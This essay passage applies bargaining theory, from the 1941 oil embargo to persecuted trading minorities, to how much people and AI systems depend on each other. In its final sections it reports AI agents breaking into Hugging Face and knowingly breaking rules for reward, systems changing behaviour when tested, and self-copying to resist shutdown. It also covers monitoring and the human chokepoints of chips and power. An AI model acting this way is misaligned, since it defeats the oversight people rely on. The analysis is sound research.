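The declining side is the one tempted to strike first, since the rising side does better by waiting. In the example, a war now is worth 20 to the rising side, while peace is worth 90 even if it concedes everything in the first period.

Fearon argues that this side fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. In his view, the United States and its allies fought the Gulf War of 1991 for this reason. If Iraq had kept Kuwait and gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained great bargaining power over countries that needed its oil, though it would not have invaded the United States. In Fearon's model, motives stay the same and each government knows exactly what the other wants and how strong it is, so sharing more information would not prevent the war.

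Scholars disagree about how often this happens. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon thinks that fear of Russia only made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, and he cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own to cause a war.

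A fall in dependence is also different from a fall in strength. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and trade was worth 15 to each. Splitting the difference gave B a total of 55. Suppose A finds a perfect substitute for everything it buys from B, so it gains nothing from the trade, while B still gains 15. A will no longer accept a share of the prize below 50, so the midpoint moves in its favour and B's total falls to 47.5. If A stopped trading altogether, B's total would be 40. Both totals are lower than before, but they are still more than the 30 B would get by fighting, now or later.

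So A's growing independence worsens B's terms, but B has a reason to attack only if it also expects to lose military strength, perhaps because A can use its new independence to arm or because B's economy will shrink without the trade.

B may still want to act early in some other way. While A needs the trade, B can threaten to stop it unless A accepts lasting limits on what it may do later, but this threat weakens as A's need declines. Powell finds the same logic in domestic politics, where a party that expects to lose power may try to prevent its successors from changing its policies, even if this makes the policies work less well. If AI systems were coming to need people less, halting AI development would be an early move of this kind.

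### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

The political scientist Dale Copeland put expectations at the centre of the debate about trade and war. He proposed his theory in *Economic Interdependence and War* (Copeland, 1996) and developed it in a 2015 book of the same title. Liberals rely on the opportunity-cost argument. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* summarises the realist view that interdependence means vulnerability, which a state may try to escape by seizing the resources and markets it needs. Copeland argues that either view can be right, depending on what leaders expect to happen to their trade. Dependence gives a state good reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but a reason to fight if it expects to be cut off.

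In a 2016 debate about the book (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*), Copeland explained how he measures dependence. In his example, two states each start with an economy of 100. Trade raises the first state's economy to 110, but the state reorganises its economy around that trade, so losing the trade later would reduce its economy to 85. Its dependence is therefore 25, the gain of 10 plus a further loss of 15. The second state's economy rises to 107 and would fall to 95, so its dependence is 12.

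Now suppose that each state could expect the equivalent of 95 from a war. The table gives the value of staying at peace, depending on how likely the trade is to continue:

| State | Trade 90% likely to continue | Trade 20% likely to continue |
|---|---|---|
| More dependent (110 with trade, 85 after a cut-off) | 107.5 | 90 |
| Less dependent (107 with trade, 95 after a cut-off) | 105.8 | 97.4 |

Only the more dependent state with a bleak outlook does better by fighting. Its current trade is the same in both columns, so a study of trade volumes alone would miss the difference. This result is also the opposite of the weak-link assumption in Oneal and Russett's work, that the less dependent state is more likely to start a war.

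Patrick Shea, a reviewer in the debate, objected that the fall to 85 is temporary, because a country that has lost its trade can go back to producing what it used to import, so its economy should return to about 100. Copeland replied that great powers worry about their relative position. If a country takes five years to get back to 100 while its rivals grow to 115 or 130, it may never again be strong enough to resist them. This turns Copeland's theory into a version of the commitment problem in which losing trade makes one side decline.

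### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan is the case Copeland treats in most detail. Before the embargo it bought about 80 per cent of its oil and roughly three-quarters of its scrap iron from the United States, and it produced very little oil itself. The United States depended far less on Japan, which took only about 6 per cent of American exports in 1940.

The United States tightened its restrictions on trade with Japan as Japan expanded. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. In July 1939 the United States gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan. In July 1940 it restricted sales of aviation fuel and the best scrap, and in September, as Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, it banned exports of all iron and steel scrap. When Japan moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets, and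 officials applied the freeze so strictly that oil sales stopped. Britain and the Dutch government in exile, which controlled the oilfields of the East Indies, took similar steps.

Japan had enough oil in storage for about two years at most, and less if it fought a major war. Its naval planners put their fleet at about 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 and expected this to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944, as ships that Congress had ordered in 1940 came into service. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 and then seized the Dutch oilfields.

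This fits both Copeland's theory and Powell's condition fairly well. Japan was highly dependent, expected to get no more oil, and faced a large and rapid loss of strength. It could have regained its oil supply by withdrawing from China and Indochina, as the United States wanted, but Japanese leaders expected that this would put them in a weaker position afterwards. The United States had about as much leverage over Japan as one country ever has over another, and Japan went to war instead of conceding.

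Shea, one of Copeland's critics, asks why Japan didn't attack before the oil stopped if expectations matter most. Copeland answers that nobody in the 1920s foresaw the collapse of world trade after 1929, and that a government which expects to lose its trade will normally try diplomacy first. Japan went through three rounds of talks in 1941, and in his account it turned decisively to war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not relent. This answer seems fair, but it makes the theory less precise about when to expect war.

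Another of Shea's objections is harder to answer. Copeland himself says Japan would have used restored oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union, which was already fighting for survival against Germany. He thinks Roosevelt kept the sanctions for this reason, knowing they would lead Japan to attack southward instead. He also accepts that Japan was determined to attack in one direction or the other. If so, better trade prospects would have changed whom Japan fought but might not have prevented a war.

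The other reviewers in McAllister and colleagues question whether trade was the root of the conflict. Richard Maass points out that Japanese leaders had wanted to dominate Manchuria for half a century, so the quarrel was more about control of a region than about trade with the United States. Benjamin Fordham notes that assassinations and other pressures had helped bring uncompromising leaders to power, who chose a war that many of them thought they would probably lose. Other leaders might have accepted the American terms. He also thinks the case fits Morrow's argument, in which conflict arises because the less dependent state uses its leverage to demand concessions.

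Japan had also largely caused its own poor trade prospects, since the United States imposed the embargo in response to Japanese conquests. The embargo helps explain why Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, but not why it had already been at war in China for more than four years.

### Does the theory hold more generally?

Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis and war involving great powers between 1790 and 1991. He judged that trade or investment mattered in 30 of them, and that his theory helped to explain 26 of those 30. Fordham objects that a sample of crises and the years before them leaves out states that got on well. Britain and the United States, for example, had little serious conflict after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96, but Copeland's method could not show whether trade helped to keep them at peace.

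Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, makes a similar criticism of the cases and doubts that the theory is as new as it looks, because the opportunity-cost argument was always about the future. A government can't lose trade that has already taken place. Gartzke also reports that since the Second World War, fewer than 4 per cent of pairs of states have traded enough for losing that trade to change the cost of a serious conflict much.

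His main objection is that if both governments correctly expect trade to make one of them relatively stronger, the other has reason to dislike the trade even when it benefits from it. If they expect different things, he argues, their beliefs explain the war better than the trade does. Copeland replies that a state may accept a relative loss in return for leverage over a growing partner. He points to American trade with China from 1985 to 2010, which he thinks secured Chinese cooperation.

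These criticisms damage Copeland's claim to have a separate theory more than his main point. Fordham himself thinks that using expected trade is simply the correct way to measure opportunity cost. In practice, though, researchers can't observe what leaders expected. They have to infer it from documents or from substitutes such as tariffs, and pessimism is easy to find in the records of a government that went to war.

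### Trade that strengthens a rival

Copeland is mostly concerned with a state that fears losing its trade. Successful trade can also lead to conflict if one side uses its gains to become a more dangerous opponent. Baliga and Sjöström describe a related problem, which they call Ethelred's trap after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave. If wealth brings power, buying off an opponent makes it a greater threat, so a government may prefer to fight before it has paid.

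Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland. Fearon suggests that the Finns refused partly because they couldn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded, starting a war that both governments would have preferred to avoid.

Such a war is less likely if each concession changes the balance only slightly. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which concessions work this way and the two sides never fight. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and each time the weaker side is barely willing to give it, so the weaker side's terms get steadily worse.

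Zeng (2024), in *Microchips and sneakers*, applies this reasoning to trade. Trade makes states richer, which helps them enforce a settlement they prefer. The economic disruption from a conflict is temporary, but a political or territorial gain can last. If a conflict cost a country 10 a year in lost trade for three years and won it territory worth 3 a year, the territory would make up for the loss after ten years. A state that can hold on to such gains has trouble promising to respect the existing deal.

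How much this matters depends on a state's ability to turn its gains from trade into military power, which Zeng calls the security externality of trade. Microchips, unlike sneakers, have obvious military uses. Zeng studies trade in strategic goods between states whose power gap is not extreme, and uses network analysis to estimate how much each side can exploit its gains. More trade can promote peace while the weaker state's relative ability to exploit its gains is small, but this effect can disappear as that ability grows.

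Zeng's main example is the United States and China. Their trade in 1990 was 3.6 times its 1980 level, and by 2010 it was more than 100 times that level. According to the simple opportunity-cost argument, the later growth should have made conflict much less likely, yet relations have become more tense. Many things besides trade changed over those decades, so this is weak evidence for Zeng's theory, and the statistical results rest on a new measure that other researchers will need to test. But the theory helps explain why governments restrict sales of chips to rivals but not sales of shoes.

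### Binding the stronger side before the shift

The main reply to the commitment problem is for the rising side to make its promise credible by giving up some of its freedom beforehand. In the two-period example, it only has to guarantee the other side a little over 40 in the second period, and it would still keep nearly 60, about three times what it expects from a war. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, since this can save it from attack. He sees an example in the old European practice of compensation, in which a power that gained territory was sometimes willing to let its rivals gain some too.

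The European Coal and Steel Community is the best-known attempt to do this through an institution. German armies had invaded France three times in seventy years. After 1945 the Allies limited West German steel production, but the United States wanted West Germany to recover, and French officials could see that the limits would not last. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing both countries' coal and steel production under a common authority. He said this would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

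France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty in April 1951. It created a High Authority that could fine firms and require them to report their investment plans, and a court to settle disputes. France gained secure access to coal from the Ruhr and could see what German heavy industry was doing. West Germany got rid of the controls that applied to it alone and joined as an equal. Its steel output more than doubled during the 1950s, to about twice the French level, without a crisis between the two countries.

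The Community probably deserves only part of the credit. American troops were stationed in West Germany, and both countries were more afraid of the Soviet Union than of each other. The military problem also needed separate arrangements. A plan for a common European army failed in the French parliament in 1954, and West Germany rearmed within NATO instead, after promising not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The High Authority also had little power over the larger member governments when they disagreed with it on something important. When demand for coal collapsed in the late 1950s, it asked for emergency powers to limit production, and they refused.

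The political scientist John Ikenberry gives a more general account in *After Victory* (2001). A state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, abandon them, or build institutions that limit what it can do. Ikenberry argues that the last option can serve the winner's interests. Weaker states cooperate more readily if they are less afraid of being dominated or abandoned, and the winner gets rules that may still favour it after its lead has shrunk. He thinks the United States did this after 1945 much more successfully than the victors had in 1815 or 1919. He also thinks American democracy helped, because allies could watch policies being made and lobby to change them.

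Ikenberry's argument depends on the leading state expecting its advantage to decline. A state that expected to keep getting stronger would have less reason to make concessions now for rules that protect it later. The United States has also set aside rules that became inconvenient. In 1971 it stopped exchanging dollars for gold, ending a central commitment of the postwar monetary system. It later blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeal court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

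Self-binding worked best where the stronger side still needed something from the others and would soon have been harmed by breaking its word. West Germany wanted equal status, export markets and protection from the Soviet Union, and it accepted the limits before it had regained its strength. It also had a more powerful ally with troops on its soil. Ukraine had much weaker protection in 1994, when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union but never fully controlled. Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders. But the agreement set up no body to enforce that promise, and it did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

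## What happened to minorities whose work could be replaced

A state that loses its trading partners usually still has an army, which limits what it can be made to give up. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, B never had to accept less than the 30 it could expect from a war. An ethnic or religious minority in a town seldom has this protection. A minority that would certainly lose a fight cannot stop the majority by force from taking whatever it likes, so it has to rely on the law, on being useful to its neighbours, or on being able to leave. Economists have used town records to study how safe such minorities were and what happened when others could do their work.

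### When usefulness protects a minority

Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, argues that a minority's usefulness can keep the peace for a long time if what the minority provides complements the majority's work instead of competing with it, and is hard for the majority both to copy and to seize. For example, a mob can't seize a merchant's contacts in a distant port the way it can seize a workshop.

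Competition is especially dangerous for people with links elsewhere. A local weaver who attacks a foreign weaver may take his cloth and also drive him out of town, leaving the attacker more customers. Attacking a local rival brings less, because he has fewer places to go and is less likely to leave. But if the foreigner supplies something the town needs, his links elsewhere protect him, because the town would lose it if he left. Rocking Our Priors' *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, which introduces a podcast interview with Jha, lists a credible threat to leave or stop producing as a separate condition for peace.

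Jha adds that the two groups need a peaceful way to share the gains. A small group that is the only provider of a valuable service can charge a lot, and its wealth gives others a reason to attack it. He thinks this happened to Chinese traders in Indonesia and South Asian traders in East Africa. Outsiders could not easily copy their networks, but the networks relied on family and community ties that kept competitors out, so a few people collected most of the profit.

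Suppose that a group of traders owns property worth 40, and that its presence is worth 10 a year to the rest of the town. The table shows what the townspeople would gain and lose by driving the traders out:

| Situation | Gain from an attack | Loss from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can do the work, and the town looks ten years ahead | 40 | 100 |
| Others can do the work, worth 8 a year to the town | 40 | 20 |
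| Nobody else can do it, but a famine makes the town look only three years ahead | 40 | 30 |
| Same famine, but the traders have already shared half their wealth | 20 | 30 |

In the second row, the town values the service as much as before, but it would lose only 2 a year by getting it from someone else. The town would now gain more from an attack than it would lose, although the traders have done nothing differently.

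### Indian ports after the trade had gone

Jha tested these ideas on relations between Hindus and Muslims in South Asia. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated shipping across the Indian Ocean. The pilgrimage to Mecca created the largest textile market in the world, and non-Muslims could not enter it. Hindus could not seize this trading network, and building a rival one on the same scale would have cost far too much. But any Muslim could join the trade, including a recent convert, so merchants had to compete with one another and local people got better prices.

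Both sides could see the value of this arrangement. In 1026 Mahmud of Ghazni, a Muslim ruler from Afghanistan, sacked the Hindu pilgrimage centre of Somnath and killed many of its inhabitants. Yet in 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so that he would settle in the neighbouring port.

By the early eighteenth century, Portuguese, Dutch and English competition had gradually ended Muslim dominance of the ocean trade. Between 1850 and 1950, about 10 per cent of the 59 towns that had been medieval trading ports had at least one Hindu–Muslim riot, compared with roughly 40 per cent of other towns. In Jha's main tests, which cover 248 towns and control for geography, the old ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns. The old ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed, which researchers usually associate with more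 violence. From 1950 to 1995, they still had about half as many riots as similar towns.

Muslim traders might have chosen towns that were already tolerant. To check this, Jha used inlets in the medieval coastline, which sheltered ships from storms and presumably had no effect on local attitudes. The estimates have the same direction as his main results, but many are imprecise.

His comparisons between different kinds of trading towns are more persuasive. Thirteen of the medieval ports had silted up by 1901, so ocean trade could not have kept the peace there, yet the reduction in riots was about the same. Towns that were ports in 1907 were no more peaceful than others. Towns on medieval inland routes, where Hindus could copy Muslim networks by carrying goods in short stages, were if anything more prone to riots.

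Jha attributes this to organisations and habits that people in the ports had built and that outlasted the trade. In Surat, a former port in Gujarat, many Muslims belong to the Bohras, a community of traders that began with Hindu converts in the eleventh century. Bohras often work in businesses that caste Hindus traditionally avoided, such as hardware, and their religious leaders influence what work members take up. The community also pays for clinics that serve non-Bohras. One Bohra told Jha that the people running an apartment complex in a mostly non-Muslim area had refused to rent to a Muslim, then offered the tenancy when they learned that the applicant was a Bohra.

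Ahmedabad is less than 140 miles from Surat and has a similar proportion of Muslims. But it developed as a political capital, where Hindus and Muslims competed for the patronage of the powerful. During the Gujarat riots of 2002, more than 324 people died there in 24 days of violence.

The study does not quite show that tolerance survived without any dependence, because new kinds of usefulness had partly replaced the old one. The Bohras still did work that their neighbours did not. In a 2005 survey of urban households, Muslims made up about 18 per cent of the population in districts run from a medieval port, but nearly 40 per cent of the small traders. The protection was also incomplete, since most of the old ports had at least one riot by 1995.

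Local tolerance seems to have mattered most where the state did least for Muslims. A port's chance of a later riot was about eight percentage points lower for each century less it had spent under Muslim rule before 1707. In independent India, towns had fewer riots when more parties were competing for power in their state. The political scientist Steven Wilkinson's explanation is that politicians are more likely to need Muslim votes in a close contest. A minority whose votes politicians need depends less on the value of its work.

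### German towns after the Reformation

Moneylending became the main occupation of Jews in medieval Germany. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, but from 1215 it in effect allowed Jews to do so at moderate rates. Jews were also more literate than most Christians, and craft guilds shut them out of many other trades.

The Protestant Reformation, which began in 1517, weakened the Church's ban on lending at interest. Martin Luther opposed such lending in principle but accepted it in practice, and John Calvin defended it. Christians in Protestant towns could now compete with Jewish lenders, while the Church tightened the ban in Catholic areas.

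In *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict*, Becker and Pascali (2018) tested whether this made Jews less safe. They recorded killings and expulsions of Jews in 1,298 cities for each century from 1300 to 1700, and compared the change in cities that became Protestant with the change in cities that stayed Catholic. After the Reformation, the chance of an attack in a given century rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, a large increase given an average of 13 per cent. Attacks became rarer over the period as a whole, but in Protestant cities they increased during the sixteenth century before declining again.

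If competition in lending was the reason, the shift should appear mainly where Jews had been lenders. Becker and Pascali found it only in cities with evidence of Jewish lending before 1500. The relative increase there was about 13 percentage points larger than in other cities, where there was almost no change. The share of printed books with anti-Jewish titles also rose in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, by about 0.3 percentage points, which is large compared with the average share of 0.3 per cent.

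Luther's preaching is another possible explanation. In 1543 he published a pamphlet that urged rulers to burn synagogues and expel Jews. Calvin was less hostile to Jews and more favourable to lending, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of religious hatred from that of competition. The shift was generally larger in cities with Calvinist rulers, as the economic explanation predicts, but the difference was rarely statistically significant.

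Becker and Pascali have no direct measure of how much Christian lending grew just after the Reformation. Their statistical evidence on this comes from 1882, when Jews had a smaller share of banking in the Protestant parts of Prussia than in the Catholic parts.

Even before the Reformation, usefulness gave Jews only limited safety. They often paid rulers special taxes for protection. Some rulers expelled them and invited them back a few years later. Rulers also had a reason not to protect them fully, because they could charge more for protection if they let violence break out from time to time.

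### Persecution during the Black Death

Plague killed about 40 per cent of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352. Many Christians blamed Jews for it, and some Jews confessed under torture to poisoning wells. *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2017) studied 124 cities that had a Jewish community and a recorded death rate. About half of these cities persecuted their Jews.

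In theory, a disaster could make a town either more or less likely to persecute a minority. It gives people a reason to look for someone to blame, and it may make them care less about the future, as with the famine in the table. But a town that has lost half its people has more need of anyone who can lend money or keep trade going.

Jedwab and colleagues found that attacks on Jews were less likely in cities where the plague had a higher death rate. At a given death rate, attacks were also less likely where Jews lent money or provided services to merchants. Old hatreds weakened the effect of high mortality. It prevented attacks less in towns close to places where Christians had accused Jews of ritual murder, and in towns where the plague arrived in January or around Easter, when Christians were more inclined to blame Jews for the death of Jesus.

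The severity of the plague probably had little to do with how a town treated its Jews. The disease entered Europe through the Sicilian port of Messina and was deadliest in the places it reached early. Before 1347, the cities it later hit hardest had persecuted Jews no more or less than other cities. But a high death rate might have prevented attacks by leaving too few healthy people to organise them, regardless of the value of Jewish lending. The finding about moneylending and trade is therefore more useful evidence than the finding about mortality.

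Lending gave the Jews of Strasbourg little protection. In February 1349, before the plague had reached the city, townspeople burned hundreds of them. The council then cancelled debts owed to Jews and distributed their cash. A loan fails Jha's test of being hard to seize, since borrowers can keep the money by killing or expelling the lender.

Becker and Pascali's data seem to contradict the finding about moneylending, because cities with Jewish lending had more attacks in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries than cities without it. Becker and Pascali point out that many cities without Jewish lending had no Jewish community to attack, and that cities with Jewish lenders were larger and had larger Jewish communities, which made both attacks and surviving records more likely. Every city in Jedwab and colleagues' sample had a Jewish community, so their comparison avoids the first problem.

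### Why tolerance lasted in one place and not the other

In both India and Germany, other people took over work that a minority had once had almost to itself. In India, European companies took much of the ocean trade from Muslims, so Hindus in the ports did not necessarily become the Muslims' rivals. But in Protestant Germany, the new lenders were often Christians in the same region, who could gain customers if Jews left.

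The two minorities had also shared their gains with different people. Muslim merchants competed on price, formed joint ventures with Hindus and paid for local public works, so many of their neighbours benefited. German Jews paid rulers for protection, while ordinary townspeople often knew them as creditors. When a ruler found other lenders, few townspeople may have had much reason to defend the Jewish lenders.

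The pace of change may have mattered too. Two centuries passed between the arrival of the Portuguese in 1498 and the end of Muslim dominance, which gave people in the ports time to find other ways to be useful. Christians had made the rule that protected Jewish lenders for themselves, and Protestants relaxed it within decades. Jha sees something similar in Spain. He thinks it expelled its Jews in 1492 partly because Jewish converts to Christianity could by then provide the administrative skills that rulers had relied on Jews for.

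These explanations fit both cases, but two cases cannot show which explanation matters most. The studies also cover different stages. Becker and Pascali can compare the centuries just before and after the change, whereas Jha's riot data begin about 150 years after Muslims lost their dominance. If violence in the ports rose while Muslims were losing that dominance, his data would not show it.

Local tolerance also does little to protect a minority from an outside threat. Jha mentions Salonica, an Ottoman port that took in Jewish refugees from Spain, who brought trading links that others there did not have. Jews lived there in relative peace for about four centuries. In 1943 the German occupiers deported nearly all of the city's Jews to Auschwitz.

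AI systems differ from the majorities in these studies in ways that could make people's prospects better or worse. Religious hatred drove much of the violence, and an AI system might have nothing like it. But Hindus in Surat had dealt with Bohras as tenants, customers and business partners for generations, and Hindu parents could teach their children to trust Bohras. Whether an AI system would keep treating people well out of habit once it no longer needed them would depend on how its developers had trained it.

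## How much people and AI systems depend on each other in 2026

Most research on peace and leverage concerns parties that still need each other, though some Indian ports stayed peaceful long after Muslim traders had lost control of the ocean trade. The research's predictions for people and AI depend on what each side would lose if the relationship ended today. To work that out, we first have to identify the two sides.

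### Who the parties are

When a firm pays for an AI system's work, the money goes to the company that owns the system. The system can't hold property or sign contracts, so it has no income to lose if the customer leaves. The trade in AI is between companies, their customers and their suppliers, and governments tax and regulate all of them. The research on states and minorities applies to the owners of AI systems with little change. A company that no longer needed its workers would gain leverage over them, whether or not its AI systems had goals of their own.

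An AI system would be a party in its own right if it had goals that lasted from one task to the next and differed from its owner's, could act on those goals (for example, by withholding its work), and could respond to people's threats and promises. It would not have to be conscious. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that developers train AI systems to pursue complex strategies, which a system can do whether or not it experiences anything.

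Current systems meet these conditions only in part. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's report as part of their evidence that, to gain reward, some AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Such systems act against their developers' wishes, but the goal of gaining reward may last no longer than the task, so it is hard to see what anyone could offer them in a lasting bargain.

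Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals give weight to what people want. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses the word for the work of making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight. A system could do both and still have the wrong goals. Rendall and colleagues note that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response. It also matters whose wishes count. A government could own a system that is perfectly aligned with its wishes and use it against everyone else.

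If an AI system gave full weight to what people want, it would have nothing to bargain over with them. The less aligned a system is with what people want, the more their safety depends on what it needs from them.

### Where the comparison with states fails

Even an AI system with lasting goals would differ from a state in ways that affect the theory. Anyone who has its files can copy it, and a capable enough system might copy itself. The copies might act as one party or as many, and a promise by one might not bind the rest. A threat to shut down one copy might deter very little if the others kept running.

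AI systems can also act much faster than governments. In the July Crisis of 1914, governments had a month to reach a settlement and still misjudged one another. Under rules OpenAI described in August 2026, its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

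A state that loses a trading partner keeps its land, farms and army. An AI system has no territory and runs on chips in buildings that people own. If it lost those people's cooperation, it would be in a poor position unless it could seize such buildings or persuade someone else to shelter it. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people, could spread copies of itself through the internet. This would make it hard to switch off, but each copy would still need somebody's chips and electricity.

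States and AI systems may differ most in their goals. The opportunity-cost argument assumes that both sides value what trade brings them. Governments nearly always want wealth and survival, but an AI system might want neither. A system that cared only about finishing a task by this evening would lose nothing if trade with people ended next year. The usual reply is that power, resources and staying in operation would help with almost any goal, so advanced systems are likely to seek them. Rendall and colleagues find this plausible, but they also quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, in which she found it hard to be very confident either that such power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

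### What AI systems need from people

Since we don't know what an AI system would want, we can reasonably measure its dependence on people by how well it could keep running and improving without them. At present it could not do either for long.

Losing electricity would have the quickest effect. Data centres need a constant supply, and their backup generators usually hold enough fuel for a few days at most. AI systems have no substitute for the people who run and repair power stations and grids.

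The loss of new chips would take much longer to matter. Existing chips would keep working after the factories closed, so the harm would be smallest at the start, unlike in the fertiliser example. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year (a figure invented for illustration), 59 per cent would still work after five years and 35 per cent after ten. The harm would keep growing because AI systems could not make replacements by themselves.

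Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. Factories there print the finest circuit patterns with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it gets their mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. These are chokepoints in the strict sense, and people control all of them.

Humanity as a whole has enormous leverage over AI systems, but no institution can use all of it because people do not act as a single party. ASML and the chipmakers want to sell, so an AI company will rarely face a supplier that wants to cut it off. Governments can block sales, as the United States did when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. It has since loosened those controls several times, and now allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chips there under certain conditions.

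*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, considers whether shortages of energy or chips might slow AI progress. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company thinks this unlikely because it sees no slowdown so far. That judgement applies while suppliers are doing their best to meet demand, and would not hold if they stopped selling.

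People also build and repair data centres, and nobody has shown that robots could do this work alone. In Project Fetch, a small Anthropic experiment, teams of employees tried to make a robot dog retrieve a beach ball, some with Claude's help and some without. Anthropic later gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. Claude had to skip the step that used a handheld controller, and a researcher operated the control program it had written to confirm that the program worked. Replacing a broken cooling pump would require far more physical skill than retrieving a ball.

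AI systems are replacing human work much faster in research. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its main levels. The last column of the table is an inference from those descriptions:

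| Level | Share of the work, August 2026 | What would happen if people left |
|---|---|---|
| AL5: AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution alone | None | Work would continue |
| AL4 ("leads"): AI does most of a task from a general instruction, and a person supervises | 26% | Work would stop once current tasks ended |
| AL3: AI does large parts of a task under close direction | More than 64% | Work would stop almost at once |
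| AL0 to AL2: less AI involvement, or none | Under 10% | Work would stop |

Claude's role in the research grew enormously in six months, but almost all of this research would still stop without people. How much work AI does is therefore a poor measure of how much it depends on people.

Human work can become more valuable as its share shrinks. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly, the whole project would go only ten times as fast, because people would need as long as before for the last tenth. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that once Claude was producing most of Anthropic's code, the time people took to review it became the constraint. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer check every proposed change. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the main remaining gap is what Anthropic calls research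 taste, the judgement of which problems are worth solving. If AI systems acquired that too, their need for human researchers might fall suddenly after hardly changing for years.

The 26 per cent is also a rough estimate, which Anthropic made from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that companies have no standard way to measure this, and that AI systems may not be reliable judges of work done by AI. Other companies may be further ahead or behind.

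### What people need from AI systems

People's use of AI is easier to measure than their dependence on it. Anthropic reports that Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the working-age population. The ratio was 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's coding tool produces 4.5 per cent of all public code changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share their work. Like trade volumes, these figures show a connection but don't measure how much would be lost if it broke.

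Most users could replace any one AI system fairly easily, since several companies sell similar ones. Losing all of them would ruin the AI companies and badly disrupt firms that have reorganised around AI, but most of the economy could go back to the methods it used in about 2022.

Users may also misjudge how much they gain from AI. Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI, but believed it made them 20 to 24 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may have disappeared, but the developers' misjudgement is a reason to distrust what people report about their own dependence.

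People would find it harder to return to older methods if they had forgotten how to use them. AI could then improve their performance while it was available but leave them less capable without it than they were before they started using it. The economy in Copeland's example similarly ended up worse off after losing its trade than before it began trading.

The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their hospitals introduced AI, these doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of procedures. After AI became routine, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without it. If the change reflects lost skill, the doctors had become about a fifth less likely to find an adenoma without AI.

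But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that it does. The study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. It did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though we would expect both to fall if the doctors had become worse. An earlier randomised trial also found that this kind of AI did not improve detection, which makes it less clear why doctors would come to rely on it.

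Other studies show a similar pattern in different kinds of work. In an experiment described in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed news items with an AI system over several weeks. They became worse at spotting fake items on their own, although they recognised real ones as well as before. By the fourth week they were also agreeing with the AI more often. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports a decline in manual planning and quality-checking among staff at one workplace. The evidence is largely self-reported, but one person's reply when colleagues discussed the problem shows why a firm might allow the decline: "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." The low price of Chinese rare earths gave manufacturers a similar reason not to pay for an alternative.

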